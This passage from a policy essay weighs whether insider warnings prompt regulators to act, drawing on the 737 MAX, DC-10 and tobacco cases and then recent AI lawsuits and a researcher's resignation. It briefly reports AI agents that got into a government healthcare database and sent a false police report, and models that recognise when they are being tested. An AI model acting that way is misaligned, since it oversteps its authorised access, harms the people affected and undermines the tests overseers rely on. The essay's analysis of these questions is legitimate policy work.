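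On 29 October 2018 Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had caused MCAS to push the nose down more than 20 times. On 7 November the FAA issued an emergency directive that told pilots how to respond if the tail surface moved by itself. A draft of the directive named MCAS, but the agency removed the name because it thought an unfamiliar term might confuse crews.

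On 3 December FAA staff estimated that if Boeing left the software as it was, the fleet would have more than 15 further fatal crashes over its 30-year life, with over 2,900 deaths, even with the emergency directive in place. The agency let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, which it expected by July 2019. The House committee never established which FAA leaders had seen the estimate. The FAA's head of safety said he was unfamiliar with the details.

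The estimate is less damning than it looks because it covered a much longer period and a much larger fleet than the decision the FAA faced that winter. It assumed 4,800 aircraft over 30 years, so 15 crashes spread evenly would mean one for every 9,600 aircraft-years of service. The fewer than 400 aircraft then in service would accumulate at most about 230 aircraft-years in the seven months before the expected fix, so the implied chance of another crash in that time was only about one in 40.

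However, the estimate also assumed that one pilot in 100 would fail to react properly. If the true figure was one in ten, the chance of another crash before July rises to about one in five. The 2012 simulator test was a reason to doubt the FAA's assumption, but the agency apparently didn't have the result. An insider who disclosed it might have changed the calculation.

Pierson had no such evidence, but he persisted. After the Lion Air crash he tried to reach Boeing's accident investigator, then wrote to the chief executive and, on 19 February 2019, to every member of the board. He asked the directors to share his concerns with the FAA and the accident investigators, but the directors never replied. On 10 March Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed after another sensor failure set off MCAS, killing 157 people and bringing the total for the two crashes to 346.

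Even then, the FAA maintained that it had no basis for grounding the MAX, while China, Britain, France, Germany and other countries grounded it within two days. On the morning of 13 March, Boeing showed officials that the two aircraft had moved in similar ways before they crashed. A part from the wreckage also indicated that the wing flaps had been up, the position in which MCAS operates. The FAA grounded the fleet that afternoon.

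The second crash was clearly the trigger, since more than four months of internal analysis had not led to a grounding. But Pierson's story supports the view less than it appears to, because all his warnings before the second crash went to Boeing, so the FAA never had the chance to ignore them. The House committee also found no evidence that the production problems he identified contributed to either crash. The FAA's own estimate is stronger evidence. FAA staff knew about the danger and the likely cause, and the agency had the power to ground the aircraft, but it did not do so until after the second crash.

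### What followed the crashes and what followed insiders

The House committee began its investigation within days of the second crash and set up a hotline for whistleblowers. Pierson also wrote three letters to the head of the FAA. The agency did not interview him until early 2020, after he had testified to the committee and members of both parties had asked why nobody had followed up on his concerns.

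The most incriminating messages became public in October 2019, seven months after the grounding. In them, Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, told a colleague in November 2016 that MCAS was behaving wildly in a simulator and that he had unknowingly lied to regulators. Forkner wasn't blowing the whistle, and a jury later acquitted him of fraud. In February 2019, before the second crash, Boeing gave the messages to Justice Department prosecutors, who were looking into past conduct. It did not give them to the FAA, which had the power to ground the planes, until October.

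Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020, 21 months after the second crash. The act requires the FAA to individually approve the company employees who act on its behalf and to assign its own safety advisers to them. It also bars the FAA from delegating work on safety-critical features until the agency has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react, which were the weak point in the case for MCAS. The act gave employees of aircraft manufacturers and their suppliers whistleblower protections similar to those that airline staff already had. The FAA was slow to carry out the law, missing a September 2021 deadline to review whether it had enough safety engineers.

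On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 shortly after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. Investigators found that four bolts had been missing since workers removed and refitted the panel at Renton, the factory Pierson had complained about. The FAA grounded 171 similar aircraft the next day and, later that month, stopped Boeing from raising MAX production above 38 a month.

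Pierson's warning about rushed work fits this failure far better than the two crashes, and the cap resembles the slowdown he had asked for in 2018. The FAA kept the cap at that level until October 2025. In April 2024, almost three months after the cap began, Pierson testified in the Senate alongside Sam Salehpour, a Boeing engineer who alleged that workers had left unsafe gaps between sections of the 787's fuselage.

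| Date | Government act | What came before it | Insiders' role |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2018 | Emergency directive to pilots | First crash | None known |
| March 2019 | MAX grounding | Second crash | None known |
| Early 2020 | FAA interviews with Pierson and factory staff | Pierson's testimony and pressure from Congress | Prompted the interviews |
| December 2020 | Certification reform law | Both crashes and long investigations | Helped shape the content |
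| January 2024 | MAX 9 grounding and production cap | Door-plug failure | None known, though Pierson had sought a pause in 2018 |
| April 2024 | Senate hearing | Door-plug failure and Salehpour's allegations | Supplied the testimony |

In this case, insiders prompted questions and hearings, but every order grounding aircraft or limiting production came after a physical failure.

### The DC-10 cargo door

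An earlier case suggests that even a near miss and a written warning may not be enough. On 12 June 1972, the rear cargo door of an American Airlines DC-10 burst open over Windsor, Ontario. The loss of pressure in the hold collapsed part of the cabin floor and damaged the controls, but the pilots landed the plane and nobody died.

Fifteen days later, Dan Applegate wrote a memo to his managers at Convair, which made parts of the DC-10 for McDonnell Douglas. Applegate, the director of product engineering, expected aircraft to be lost during the DC-10's 20 or more years of service unless the design changed, according to Design News' *Designed for Disaster*. Convair's managers decided not to pass the warning on, reasoning that McDonnell Douglas must already know about the problem.

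The FAA knew about the door, and its western office had started to draft a binding directive. But RealClearHistory's *Design Disaster That Doomed Turkish Air 981* (2019) recounts that the agency's administrator and the president of the company's Douglas division agreed between themselves that the directive wasn't necessary. Pilotfriend, an aviation website, adds that the division president was worried about sales. In place of the directive, the manufacturer issued service bulletins, which recommended changes to airlines but didn't ground any aircraft.

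On 3 March 1974 the cargo door of a Turkish Airlines DC-10 opened after take-off from Paris. The aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. One of the recommended changes to the door was incomplete. Applegate's memo came to light only when lawyers searched the files, according to MiGFlug's *Turkish Airlines 981* (2026).

The FAA then made the work compulsory. A later version of its order, *74-08-04 McDonnell Douglas* (1975), requires airlines to install inspection ports in the doors and check how they operate before any further flight. The order refers airlines to a company bulletin dated 19 June 1972, a week after the near miss, so at least part of the remedy had existed for almost two years before the crash.

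The memo and the near miss failed as warnings for different reasons. No official received Applegate's memo, so we can't know how the FAA would have responded to it. Officials did know about the near miss, had the power to act and were drafting an order, but the agency's head trusted the company to deal with the problem voluntarily. Something similar happened with the Boeing 747, when a cargo door came off United Airlines Flight 811 in 1989 and nine people died. According to the FAA's *Boeing 747-122*, investigators attributed the accident partly to slow action by Boeing and the agency after an earlier door had opened.

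A near miss is sometimes enough to make regulators act, however. In January 2013 the FAA grounded the Boeing 787 after two battery failures that killed nobody. Michael Collins, a retired FAA engineer, told the Senate Commerce Committee that a specialist at the agency had earlier proposed enclosing the battery in a steel box with a vent to the outside. Managers had overruled the proposal. The FAA required a box of that kind before the aircraft could fly again.

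Officials don't always wait for deaths, so the strict version of this view is wrong. The 787 and door-plug cases fit a looser version, in which officials wait for a physical event that nobody can dispute. The Hugging Face breach of July 2026, which followed internal warnings, was arguably such an event for AI, though the resulting demands for information were much milder than grounding aircraft.

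### Warnings that nobody remembers

Applegate and Pierson are well known because disasters followed their warnings. A collection of such cases will make warnings look useless even if managers and officials usually heed them, because any warning about the cause of a crash that happened had already failed to prevent it.

Suppose engineers in an industry raise 1,000 serious warnings. Managers or officials act on 600 and ignore 400, four of which are followed by disasters. A historian who looks only at the disasters will find four warnings, all ignored, although only 40% of all warnings were ignored. The historian will also overestimate how often ignoring a warning is dangerous, since 396 of the 400 ignored warnings were not followed by a disaster.

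Nobody knows how many warnings have been forgotten because no disaster followed, but the Senate Commerce Committee collected some examples. At least 13 FAA engineers, a pilot and four managers raised concerns about how the agency had evaluated the 737 MAX's rudder controls. The FAA certified the aircraft anyway, and neither of its two crashes involved the rudder. The engineers may still have been right, because a design can be too risky without ever causing an accident. But their warning would be much better known if a rudder failure had caused a crash.

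Other warnings got results without a disaster. Martin Bickeboeller, a senior Boeing engineer, complained that 787 parts from suppliers did not meet company and FAA requirements. After he went to the FAA in 2014, the agency confirmed his allegations and issued a corrective action plan to Boeing. He still considered the response inadequate and said the company had removed him from assignments for raising such problems.

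Collins remembered many smaller successes from his early years at the FAA. When engineers there found that a design broke the rules, they worked with the manufacturer until the design complied. Warnings that work this way leave no crash to investigate, and newspapers seldom report them.

These examples show that warnings can matter before a disaster, but they don't undermine the narrower claim that warnings lead to a halt only after one. Starting from the government's acts instead of from the disasters can help reduce the bias. The FAA's groundings of the DC-10 in 1979, the 787 in 2013, the MAX in 2019 and the MAX 9 in 2024 all followed an accident or a fire. Bickeboeller's complaint led to a plan for correcting a supply chain, which interferes with a company much less than a grounding does. This pattern suggests that insiders will win modest corrections more often than an order to stop.

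### What insiders contribute to the law

People who put more faith in early warnings reply that the date of a law is a poor measure of an insider's influence, because a crash may force Congress to act but legislators still have to decide what to write. According to the Senate Commerce Committee, five insiders, including Pierson, Ewbank, Collins and Bickeboeller, provided information and recommendations that shaped the 2020 law. The committee's chair, Maria Cantwell, thanked them for "invaluable insight" in *Commerce Committee Releases Aviation Safety Whistleblower Report* (2021).

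Some of the law's provisions match the insiders' complaints. Ewbank objected that Boeing could certify the MAX against outdated standards because it counted as a new version of an old aircraft, and the law required the FAA to revise that rule. But a committee has reasons to give its witnesses generous credit, and an international panel of experts that the FAA convened had recommended a similar revision. The insiders probably affected the law's details and priorities more than its general direction. Their influence also continued after the vote through an expert review of Boeing's safety culture, which the law required. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Statement on Independent Expert Panel Report Critical of Boeing Safety Culture* describes the review's criticism of the company.

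The content of a law could matter even more for AI. After a serious accident, legislators would probably turn to whatever proposal was ready, and a proposal that only blocked releases would not stop training. An insider who had already explained how a dangerous model behaved before release could help ensure that the law also covered training.

This reply depends on the first disaster leaving time to learn from it. In aviation it usually does, because a crash kills the people on one flight and regulators can then issue an order to protect passengers on later ones. People who fear that an advanced AI system could permanently escape human control can't count on that time, because in their worst case nobody could write the law afterwards.

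Less extreme AI harms raise a different problem because they may be hard to trace. If an AI model gradually weakened a company's security or gave thousands of people slightly bad advice, investigators might struggle to identify the model, let alone the training decision behind it. A plane crash has a date, a wreck and usually a flight recorder. The FAA grounded the MAX once officials could overlay the traces of the two flights that crashed, but an AI regulator might never have such clear evidence.

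## The view that documents work slowly through courts and laws

Cigarettes kill smokers one at a time, decades after they start smoking, rather than all at once as in a plane crash, and no single death reveals what the manufacturer knew. People who take tobacco as their model think insiders matter most for harms of this kind. They think an insider changes policy mainly by getting internal records to courts, regulators and scholars, who may need years to act on them.

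### What a company lawyer wrote in 1963

On 17 July 1963 Addison Yeaman, general counsel of the tobacco company Brown & Williamson, wrote a memo about the US Surgeon General's forthcoming report on smoking. "We are, then, in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug," he wrote (reproduced in Frontline's *Addison Yeaman Memo*). He expected critics to demand health warnings, advertising limits and higher taxes.

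In the memo, Yeaman stated as his own view that nicotine was addictive. He also listed lung cancer, heart disease and emphysema among the effects of smoking, but only as what he assumed the Surgeon General's committee would say, and he added that the industry challenged those charges. A lawyer could therefore use the memo to prove that a senior officer thought nicotine was addictive, but would need other records to prove that the company accepted the link with cancer.

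Yeaman also explained why a company's knowledge might matter in court. Cigarette makers had won all but one of the smokers' lawsuits that reached judgment, by arguing that the smoker had accepted the risk. He thought a printed warning would strengthen that defence, but he worried that jurors might blame the seller more than the smoker if the seller had known of the danger and failed to make the product safe. Internal records encourage jurors to make that comparison by shifting attention from the smoker's knowledge to the company's.

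The Surgeon General's report concluded in January 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer in men. Congress ordered warning labels the following year. The memo stayed secret for almost 31 years.

### The leak and the witnesses

On 14 April 1994 the heads of the seven largest American tobacco companies, including Thomas Sandefur of Brown & Williamson, each told a House subcommittee under oath that nicotine was not addictive. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Tobacco Under Oath* sets their answers beside Yeaman's memo.

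Less than a month later, according to the encyclopedia entry *Documents*, a box of several thousand pages of Brown & Williamson's confidential papers arrived at the University of California, San Francisco, for Stanton Glantz, a professor who campaigned against smoking. The sender used the name "Mr. Butts". Merrell Williams, a paralegal at a law firm that worked for the company, had copied the papers. Richard Scruggs, a trial lawyer, and Mike Moore, the attorney general of Mississippi, passed Williams's papers to Congress, and the *New York Times* started reporting on the company's files on 7 May.

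The timing made the contradiction embarrassing, but prosecutors never charged the executives with perjury. Most of them had testified to Congress only about their own beliefs, and a memo someone else wrote in 1963 was weak evidence of what they believed in 1994.

The documents were more useful to people who had time to study them. Glantz and his colleagues published their analysis in the medical journal *JAMA* in July 1995. *Looking through a keyhole at the tobacco industry* explains that they combined the anonymous box with material from Congress and the private papers of a former officer of British American Tobacco, Brown & Williamson's parent company. Their companion article, *Nicotine and addiction. The Brown and Williamson documents* (1995), traced the two companies' research and comments on nicotine over 22 years, which made it hard to dismiss Yeaman's remark as one lawyer's opinion.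 Brown & Williamson went to court to get the documents back, but the California courts refused, and the university put them online.

Jeffrey Wigand, Brown & Williamson's head of research until the company fired him in 1993, could explain such records as an insider. He recorded an interview with CBS in 1995, but the network held it back that autumn because it feared being sued for inducing him to break a confidentiality agreement. In November, despite the agreement, he testified under oath in Mississippi's lawsuit against the industry. The *Wall Street Journal* published the testimony in January 1996, and CBS broadcast the interview on 4 February, after a delay of about three months. Wigand accused Sandefur of lying to Congress about addiction.

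Wigand had also been helping the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in confidence. Early in 1994 the agency started investigating whether cigarette makers controlled nicotine levels in their products, and it gave its industry informants code names. The informants helped mainly by telling investigators where to look. The agency then found patent and shipping records for Y-1, a tobacco plant bred to contain about twice the usual amount of nicotine, and presented the findings to Congress that June. It could cite those records without exposing anyone. Lawyers for Minnesota later used a 1963 memo in which a Brown & Williamson researcher described a programme to obtain, "by genetic means, any level of nicotine desired", according to Multinational Monitor's *Smoking Guns II*.

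### Why the FDA's rule failed

The FDA cared about the companies' intentions because the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 counts something as a drug if its makers "intended" it to affect the body. The agency had long said that this definition did not cover ordinary cigarettes. In August 1995 it proposed treating nicotine as a drug and cigarettes as devices for delivering nicotine, and it issued the final rule a year later. The rule banned sales to anyone under 18 and restricted advertising and vending machines.

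Justice Sandra Day O'Connor's opinion for the Supreme Court in *Food and Drug Administration v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corporation* (2000) listed the FDA's three grounds for finding intent. Nicotine's effects were so well known that manufacturers must have foreseen them. Consumers smoked mainly to get those effects. And the manufacturers' own statements, research and actions revealed that they had designed cigarettes to supply active doses. Only the third ground depended on what the companies had said and done in private. The FDA could have attempted the rule without insiders, but it would have lacked some of its best evidence.

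Tobacco companies sued. In 1997 a trial court upheld part of the rule but let only the ban on sales to minors take effect while the case continued. An appeals court rejected the FDA's authority altogether in 1998, and the Supreme Court did the same by five votes to four on 21 March 2000, according to the O'Connor Institute's *FDA v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp*.

The majority assumed, without deciding, that the companies could have intended nicotine's effects, and still ruled against the FDA. The Act requires the agency to keep unsafe drugs and devices off the market. The FDA had found that tobacco killed more than 400,000 Americans a year, and no instructions for use could make cigarettes safe, so the Court reasoned that the agency would have to ban them. Congress clearly hadn't wanted that. Quimbee's *Food and Drug Administration v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp* notes that Congress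 had passed six laws on tobacco without giving any agency this authority. More leaked documents would not have helped the FDA, because the Court treated its evidence of harm as a reason to deny it authority.

An agency that tried to stop AI training under an old statute would run a similar risk. O'Connor wrote that judges should use common sense about how Congress would delegate a decision of such economic and political magnitude. The Court has since developed this idea into the "major questions" doctrine, which requires clear authorisation from Congress for such decisions, and a halt to frontier training would almost certainly qualify. The parallel isn't exact, because Congress has not passed a series of laws that assume frontier training will continue, and judges tend to give the executive more freedom when it invokes national security, as the Commerce Department did against Anthropic in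 June 2026. Still, an agency with excellent evidence from an insider can lose in court if no statute clearly authorises it to act.

### Settlement, judgment and statute

The states had a better legal position than the FDA. In May 1994 Mississippi sued the industry to recover what it had spent on treating sick smokers through Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The companies' usual defence, that smokers had chosen to smoke, didn't fit a claim by a state for its own spending. Dozens of states followed. Four settled separately, and in November 1998 the companies signed the Master Settlement Agreement with the other 46. They agreed to pay about $206 billion over 25 years and accept limits on their marketing.

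The settlements also forced the companies to publish records they had produced in discovery, when each side in a lawsuit can compel the other to hand over evidence. The archive now holds more than 14 million documents, according to *Tobacco is “our industry and we must support it”*. Williams had copied only a few thousand pages, but his leak mattered more for its timing than its size, because lawyers learned from it early on that the industry's files were worth fighting for. The companies still withhold some records as privileged or confidential, according to *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute of Medicine Report*.

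The federal government sued the tobacco industry under racketeering law in 1999. The case depended on internal records more than any other, because the government had to prove that the companies knew their public statements were false. In August 2006 a federal judge ruled that they had deceived the public for decades. But an appeals court had already barred her from making them give up past profits, and further appeals delayed the corrective statements she ordered until November 2017.

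None of this gave the FDA any power over cigarettes. A 1998 Senate bill would have done so but failed. Congress passed the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act in June 2009, nine years after the Supreme Court's ruling, as Tobacco Control Laws' *Food and Drug Administration v. Brown & Williamson* notes. By then Philip Morris, the largest manufacturer, supported regulation, and Democrats controlled Congress and the presidency. The case against the industry had been strong for years, so politics probably explains the date better than the documents do. The law still does not let the FDA ban cigarettes outright.

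| Event | Date | Time since the leak of May 1994 | Role of internal records |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA proposes its rule | August 1995 | 1 year 3 months | Evidence of intent |
| FDA issues the final rule | August 1996 | 2 years 3 months | Evidence of intent |
| Settlement with 46 states | November 1998 | 4 years 6 months | Pressure on the companies to settle |
| Supreme Court strikes down the rule | March 2000 | 5 years 10 months | None, since the Court left intent undecided |
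| Racketeering judgment | August 2006 | 12 years 3 months | Proof of deception |
| Congress gives the FDA authority | June 2009 | 15 years 1 month | Background to the political case |

The statute came about 15 years after the leak and about 45 years after the Surgeon General's report. At the FDA's figure of 400,000 deaths a year, roughly six million Americans died of smoking-related illnesses in those 15 years. A prompt law would have saved only a small share of them, because most had already smoked for decades, but it could have done more for the teenagers who started smoking during that time.

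The case that the leak triggered any of these events is weak. The FDA had started its investigation before the box arrived, and Mississippi's lawyers were already working on their lawsuit. The papers most likely strengthened both efforts and led to an earlier settlement. Too much else happened in the 15 years before the 2009 law for anyone to say when it would have passed without Williams.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

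By 1994 researchers had measured how many people tobacco killed, so the documents only had to show what the companies knew. The AI harms that might justify a halt to training mostly haven't happened yet. A leaked memo could prove that a company's researchers expect their next model to escape human control, but a court would still have to decide whether they were right.

AI companies' opponents can cite some actual incidents. On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits sued five AI companies in San Francisco. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) describes AI agents that got into an Australian government healthcare database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. But *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) reports that most of the incidents investigators have examined are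 not known to have caused real-world harm. These incidents are weak support for stopping an industry compared with 400,000 deaths a year.

Another difference is that tobacco executives denied the danger under oath, so a single memo could embarrass them. AI executives talk about the danger in public, so a memo acknowledging it would not expose a secret. The nonprofits' complaint quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who has told reporters he sees about a 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly."

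Supporters of the documentary route can answer that such admissions are too general to help a regulator much, while an internal record could show that managers knew a specific model had failed a specific test and told customers or officials otherwise. Eight states have already alleged concealment, accusing OpenAI in October 2026 of hiding ChatGPT's risks to public safety (Nagle, 2026, *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging It Misled the Public About ChatGPT’s Safety*). Their legal theory resembles that of the tobacco cases, but the suit is mainly about harm to users, and a company could fix a chatbot's behaviour towards teenagers while training ever more capable models.

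Speed is the harder problem for this view. If someone had leaked equally damaging records on 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT, tobacco's timetable would put the settlement in May 2027 and the statute at the end of 2037. Cigarettes changed little between 1994 and 2009, so the law still fitted them when it passed. A law passed 15 years after a leaked AI test result would regulate a model that nobody used any more.

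### Whether courts can move faster

People who favour the documentary route reply that a court can act long before a final judgment, as Florida is asking one to do against OpenAI. The state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued the company in June 2026, alleging among other things that it had misrepresented ChatGPT's safety. On 26 September, Axios reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents of problematic model behaviour, while the public knew of dozens. Within two days, Florida had cited that report in a motion for a temporary injunction. The injunction would bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). If granted, it would come close to the top rung of the ladder of intervention.

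Non-public information can evidently reach a court very quickly, though it isn't clear that an insider supplied it in this case. Insiders are also unusually valuable when the state requests a temporary injunction, because the judge may rule before discovery has produced much, and the state has to rely largely on the evidence it already holds. A leaked test result or a former employee's sworn statement could supply evidence that the state would otherwise get from the company's files a year or two later.

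Florida may not get the order, because courts generally grant such injunctions only to a plaintiff who will probably win the case and would suffer serious harm by waiting. Florida might convince a judge that OpenAI misled parents but fail to show that restricting training is the right remedy. By September the case had already gone to federal court and back (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*), and the motion was still pending on 13 November. OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had better safeguards, but it appears to have announced the pause before Florida asked for the order.

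Other plaintiffs have made even broader requests. Some of the eight states' demands would restrict self-improving AI models unless OpenAI can show they are aligned with human values (Xinhua, *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks*, 2026). The nonprofits want a judge to stop all five companies from developing or deploying new models. They argue that the companies violate California's unfair competition law by endangering public health and interfering with other people's property, including computer systems (Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026). They also say they have had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat. This is an ambitious use of a consumer statute, and a court could well leave a halt to frontier training to legislators.

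AI cases that have gone past the opening stage have been slow. The *New York Times* sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that almost three years later a judge had not ruled on the main question, whether training on copyrighted work is fair use. In July 2026 the newspaper and other publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for allegedly deleting ChatGPT logs and concealing for two years that it had tools to search its training data for their work, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. If the accusation is right, discovery yields only what a company has kept and admits to having. An insider who knows which records exist can tell a plaintiff's lawyers what to ask for, much as the FDA's informants told its investigators.

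A recent case against the social media company Meta followed the whole route from leaked documents to a legal settlement. In September 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* used internal records copied by the former employee Frances Haugen to report that the company knew Instagram could harm teenage girls. Several attorneys general then investigated, and 29 states sued in 2023. In August 2026, a week into the trial, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle the claims of 47 states (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director, had testified that the company consistently put profits before safety.

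Meta's settlement came four years and eleven months after the first reports, slightly longer than the tobacco companies took to settle after the Brown & Williamson leak, so litigation has evidently not sped up much in 30 years. The payment equaled about a month of Meta's revenue, which was $201 billion in 2025. Meta also agreed to change its products, including by capping children's daily use and ending notifications during school hours. A comparable settlement with an AI company might impose useful safety measures, but it would probably come several generations of models too late to stop the training run that first alarmed an insider.

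Securities law can work faster because it requires companies to disclose some risks even if nobody leaks them. A company that wants to sell shares to the public must describe the material risks in a registration statement, and investors can sue if the statement misleads them. Insiders can also report false statements to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), as some did in 2024 over OpenAI's agreements with its staff. The SEC has occasionally moved quickly, as when Facebook agreed to pay $100 million to settle the agency's charge that it had misled investors about the misuse of user data, sixteen months after Christopher Wylie's disclosures about Cambridge Analytica.

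But this body of law protects investors from deception rather than the public from danger, and it gives the SEC no power to stop a training run. An insider with test results could use it against a company that had lied about them, but it offers much less against a candid company. In an amended registration statement on 10 November 2026, Anthropic warned that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident might be more than the entire insurance industry could cover. Two days later the nonprofits quoted the warning as a reason to halt Anthropic's work. Under securities law, the same warning probably protects the company, because investors can't easily complain about a risk it disclosed.

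## The view that governments should discount insider alarm

Many insiders who warn about AI bring no internal records for a government to check. Sceptics think officials should give such warnings little weight, even when the insider is sincere. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, made a moderate case for this in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (Interconnects, 2026), an essay published two days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He accepts that Coxon acted in good faith and that AI could cause disasters, such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. But he considers human extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, and he thinks many employees of the leading companies, especially Anthropic, are out of touch.

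Coxon's statement also gave officials little they could act on. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained that the statement named no project that a regulator could shut down and no occasion when managers had ignored a warning sign. She quoted Ian Krietzberg, a journalist at Puck News, who said Coxon had revealed no non-public information about either company's practices.

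### Who goes to work at an AI company

People who believe AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and their colleagues then reinforce the belief. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, give this as one reason to expect inflated estimates of the danger. They think the effect is stronger among AI safety researchers, for whom a high estimate has become a way to signal commitment. Frightened people may also be more likely to seek safety jobs and to resign publicly, so sceptics treat a resignation as weak evidence of danger.

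*Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (Goertzel, 2026) applies the argument to Coxon. In 2021, before working on any frontier model, Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London college for people who want to change how politics works. Goertzel, an AI researcher, places Coxon in the effective altruism movement, which tries to do as much good as possible and often treats AI as the greatest threat to humanity's future. An organisation within the movement has long advised talented young people to join AI companies and change them from inside. Goertzel grants that Coxon is sincere and technically skilled, but concludes that Coxon feared AI before working on frontier models.

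Coxon worked on pre-training, not safety, so the simplest version of the argument, about who takes safety jobs, doesn't fit him. Goertzel's version does, because it concerns what people believed when they joined, whatever their team. But selection also works in the other direction. People who think frontier training is indefensible mostly don't apply, and those who stay have salaries and shares that give them a reason to play down the danger. It isn't obvious which effect is larger.

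It matters more whether the insider saw something at work that outsiders couldn't have seen. Worry may make an engineer quicker to notice and report a strange test result, but it doesn't produce the result. By this standard, most of Coxon's warning was weak. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but feared that it would have to cut corners later. He also said that models now routinely recognise when someone is testing them, which is an observation an inspector could follow up.

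### Building models and predicting disasters

An engineer can know how to train a model without knowing how it will affect society. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said in April 2026 that even the leaders of AI companies aren't qualified to predict AI's effects on employment, according to Business Today's *‘Dario is wrong, knows absolutely nothing...’* (2026). Extinction is much harder to predict than unemployment, because economists can at least study how earlier technologies affected jobs.

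Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasters can only guess at the chance of extinction by AI, because nobody has a comparable set of past cases or a reliable theory of how it would happen. Insurers, by contrast, estimate the risk of a car crash from the records of similar drivers. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids by extrapolating from thousands of small impacts, because they understand the physics. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median "superforecaster", someone with a strong record of predicting other events, put it at 0.38%. The participants spent months trying to persuade each other, but few changed their minds.

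A good track record doesn't show who is right about such rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a figure below 1%. That forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million danger by a factor of 10,000. Yet under a standard scoring rule, an observer would need something like a hundred million forecasts to tell confidently from the results which forecaster was better.

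Insiders' supporters can reply that the people who worried about AI have often been right about what it would be able to do. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, notes that superforecasters in 2022 gave AI a 2.3% chance of achieving a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. It did so in July 2025. In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic, working with its model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Williams broadly sympathises with the sceptics but thinks they must accept that the insiders may be right.

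Lambert replies that early believers in AI can be right many times and still be wrong about what comes next. They expect models to speed up AI research until progress explodes, whereas he expects human bottlenecks and the models' uneven abilities to limit the gains. Evidence published since his essay makes his view harder to defend but doesn't refute it. Williams cites an assessment by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, which found that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had improved on benchmarks at nearly twice their earlier rate. AI itself probably accounted for most of the current acceleration.

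This record should make officials listen when an insider predicts what the next model will be able to do. It is a much weaker reason to trust a prediction that the model will kill people, because that also depends on the model's goals, the company's precautions and how other people respond.

### Who gains from alarm

Alarm can be good for business, because a company that says its product might end the world is also telling investors that the product is extremely powerful. *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) objects to a story in which superintelligence is inevitable and only its builders can keep everyone safe from it. Yann LeCun thinks the companies may be fooling themselves. He called the fuss over Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model "BS from self-delusion", according to telecomlive.in's *Meta’s most-popular former employee and father of AI Yann LeCun*. He was responding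 to a security company's claim that smaller, cheaper models could do much of the same work in finding software flaws. If that claim is right, Anthropic's model was less special than advertised, but the ability to find such flaws is more widespread, which is also a concern.

Regulation can also benefit the companies that ask for it. A large company can afford a team to comply with testing rules that would shut down a small competitor or a project that gives its models away. In September 2026, after several AI executives called for regulation, Vice President JD Vance said their requests felt like "a bit of a trojan horse", in a clip posted by Rupar (2026). He still wanted Congress and the White House to agree on rules that address the risks while keeping the United States ahead of China, according to IANS's *Vance questions AI firms’ push for regulation* (2026).

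Others, including David Sacks, an influential adviser to President Trump on AI, and his podcast co-hosts, suggested that the alarm after Coxon's resignation was a coordinated "psyop" tied to the elections and to competition from open-source AI (Basu, 2026, *I am the Hoax Buster*). Lambert sees only opportunistic coordination with the media, including an exclusive story arranged with the *Wall Street Journal*. He has more reason than most to fear a plot, because he supports open models, which anyone can download, and expects governments to restrict them severely if somebody uses one for a deliberate attack. Planning an announcement to attract attention is ordinary practice and is not evidence for or against the warning.

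The charge of self-interest fits Coxon poorly. He resigned two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he gave up a stake in the company whose value, according to the charge, his alarm would raise. He still has shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, and Goertzel notes that Coxon hopes to go into public advocacy about AI, where a famous resignation helps. Those interests are real but seem small compared with the stake he gave up.

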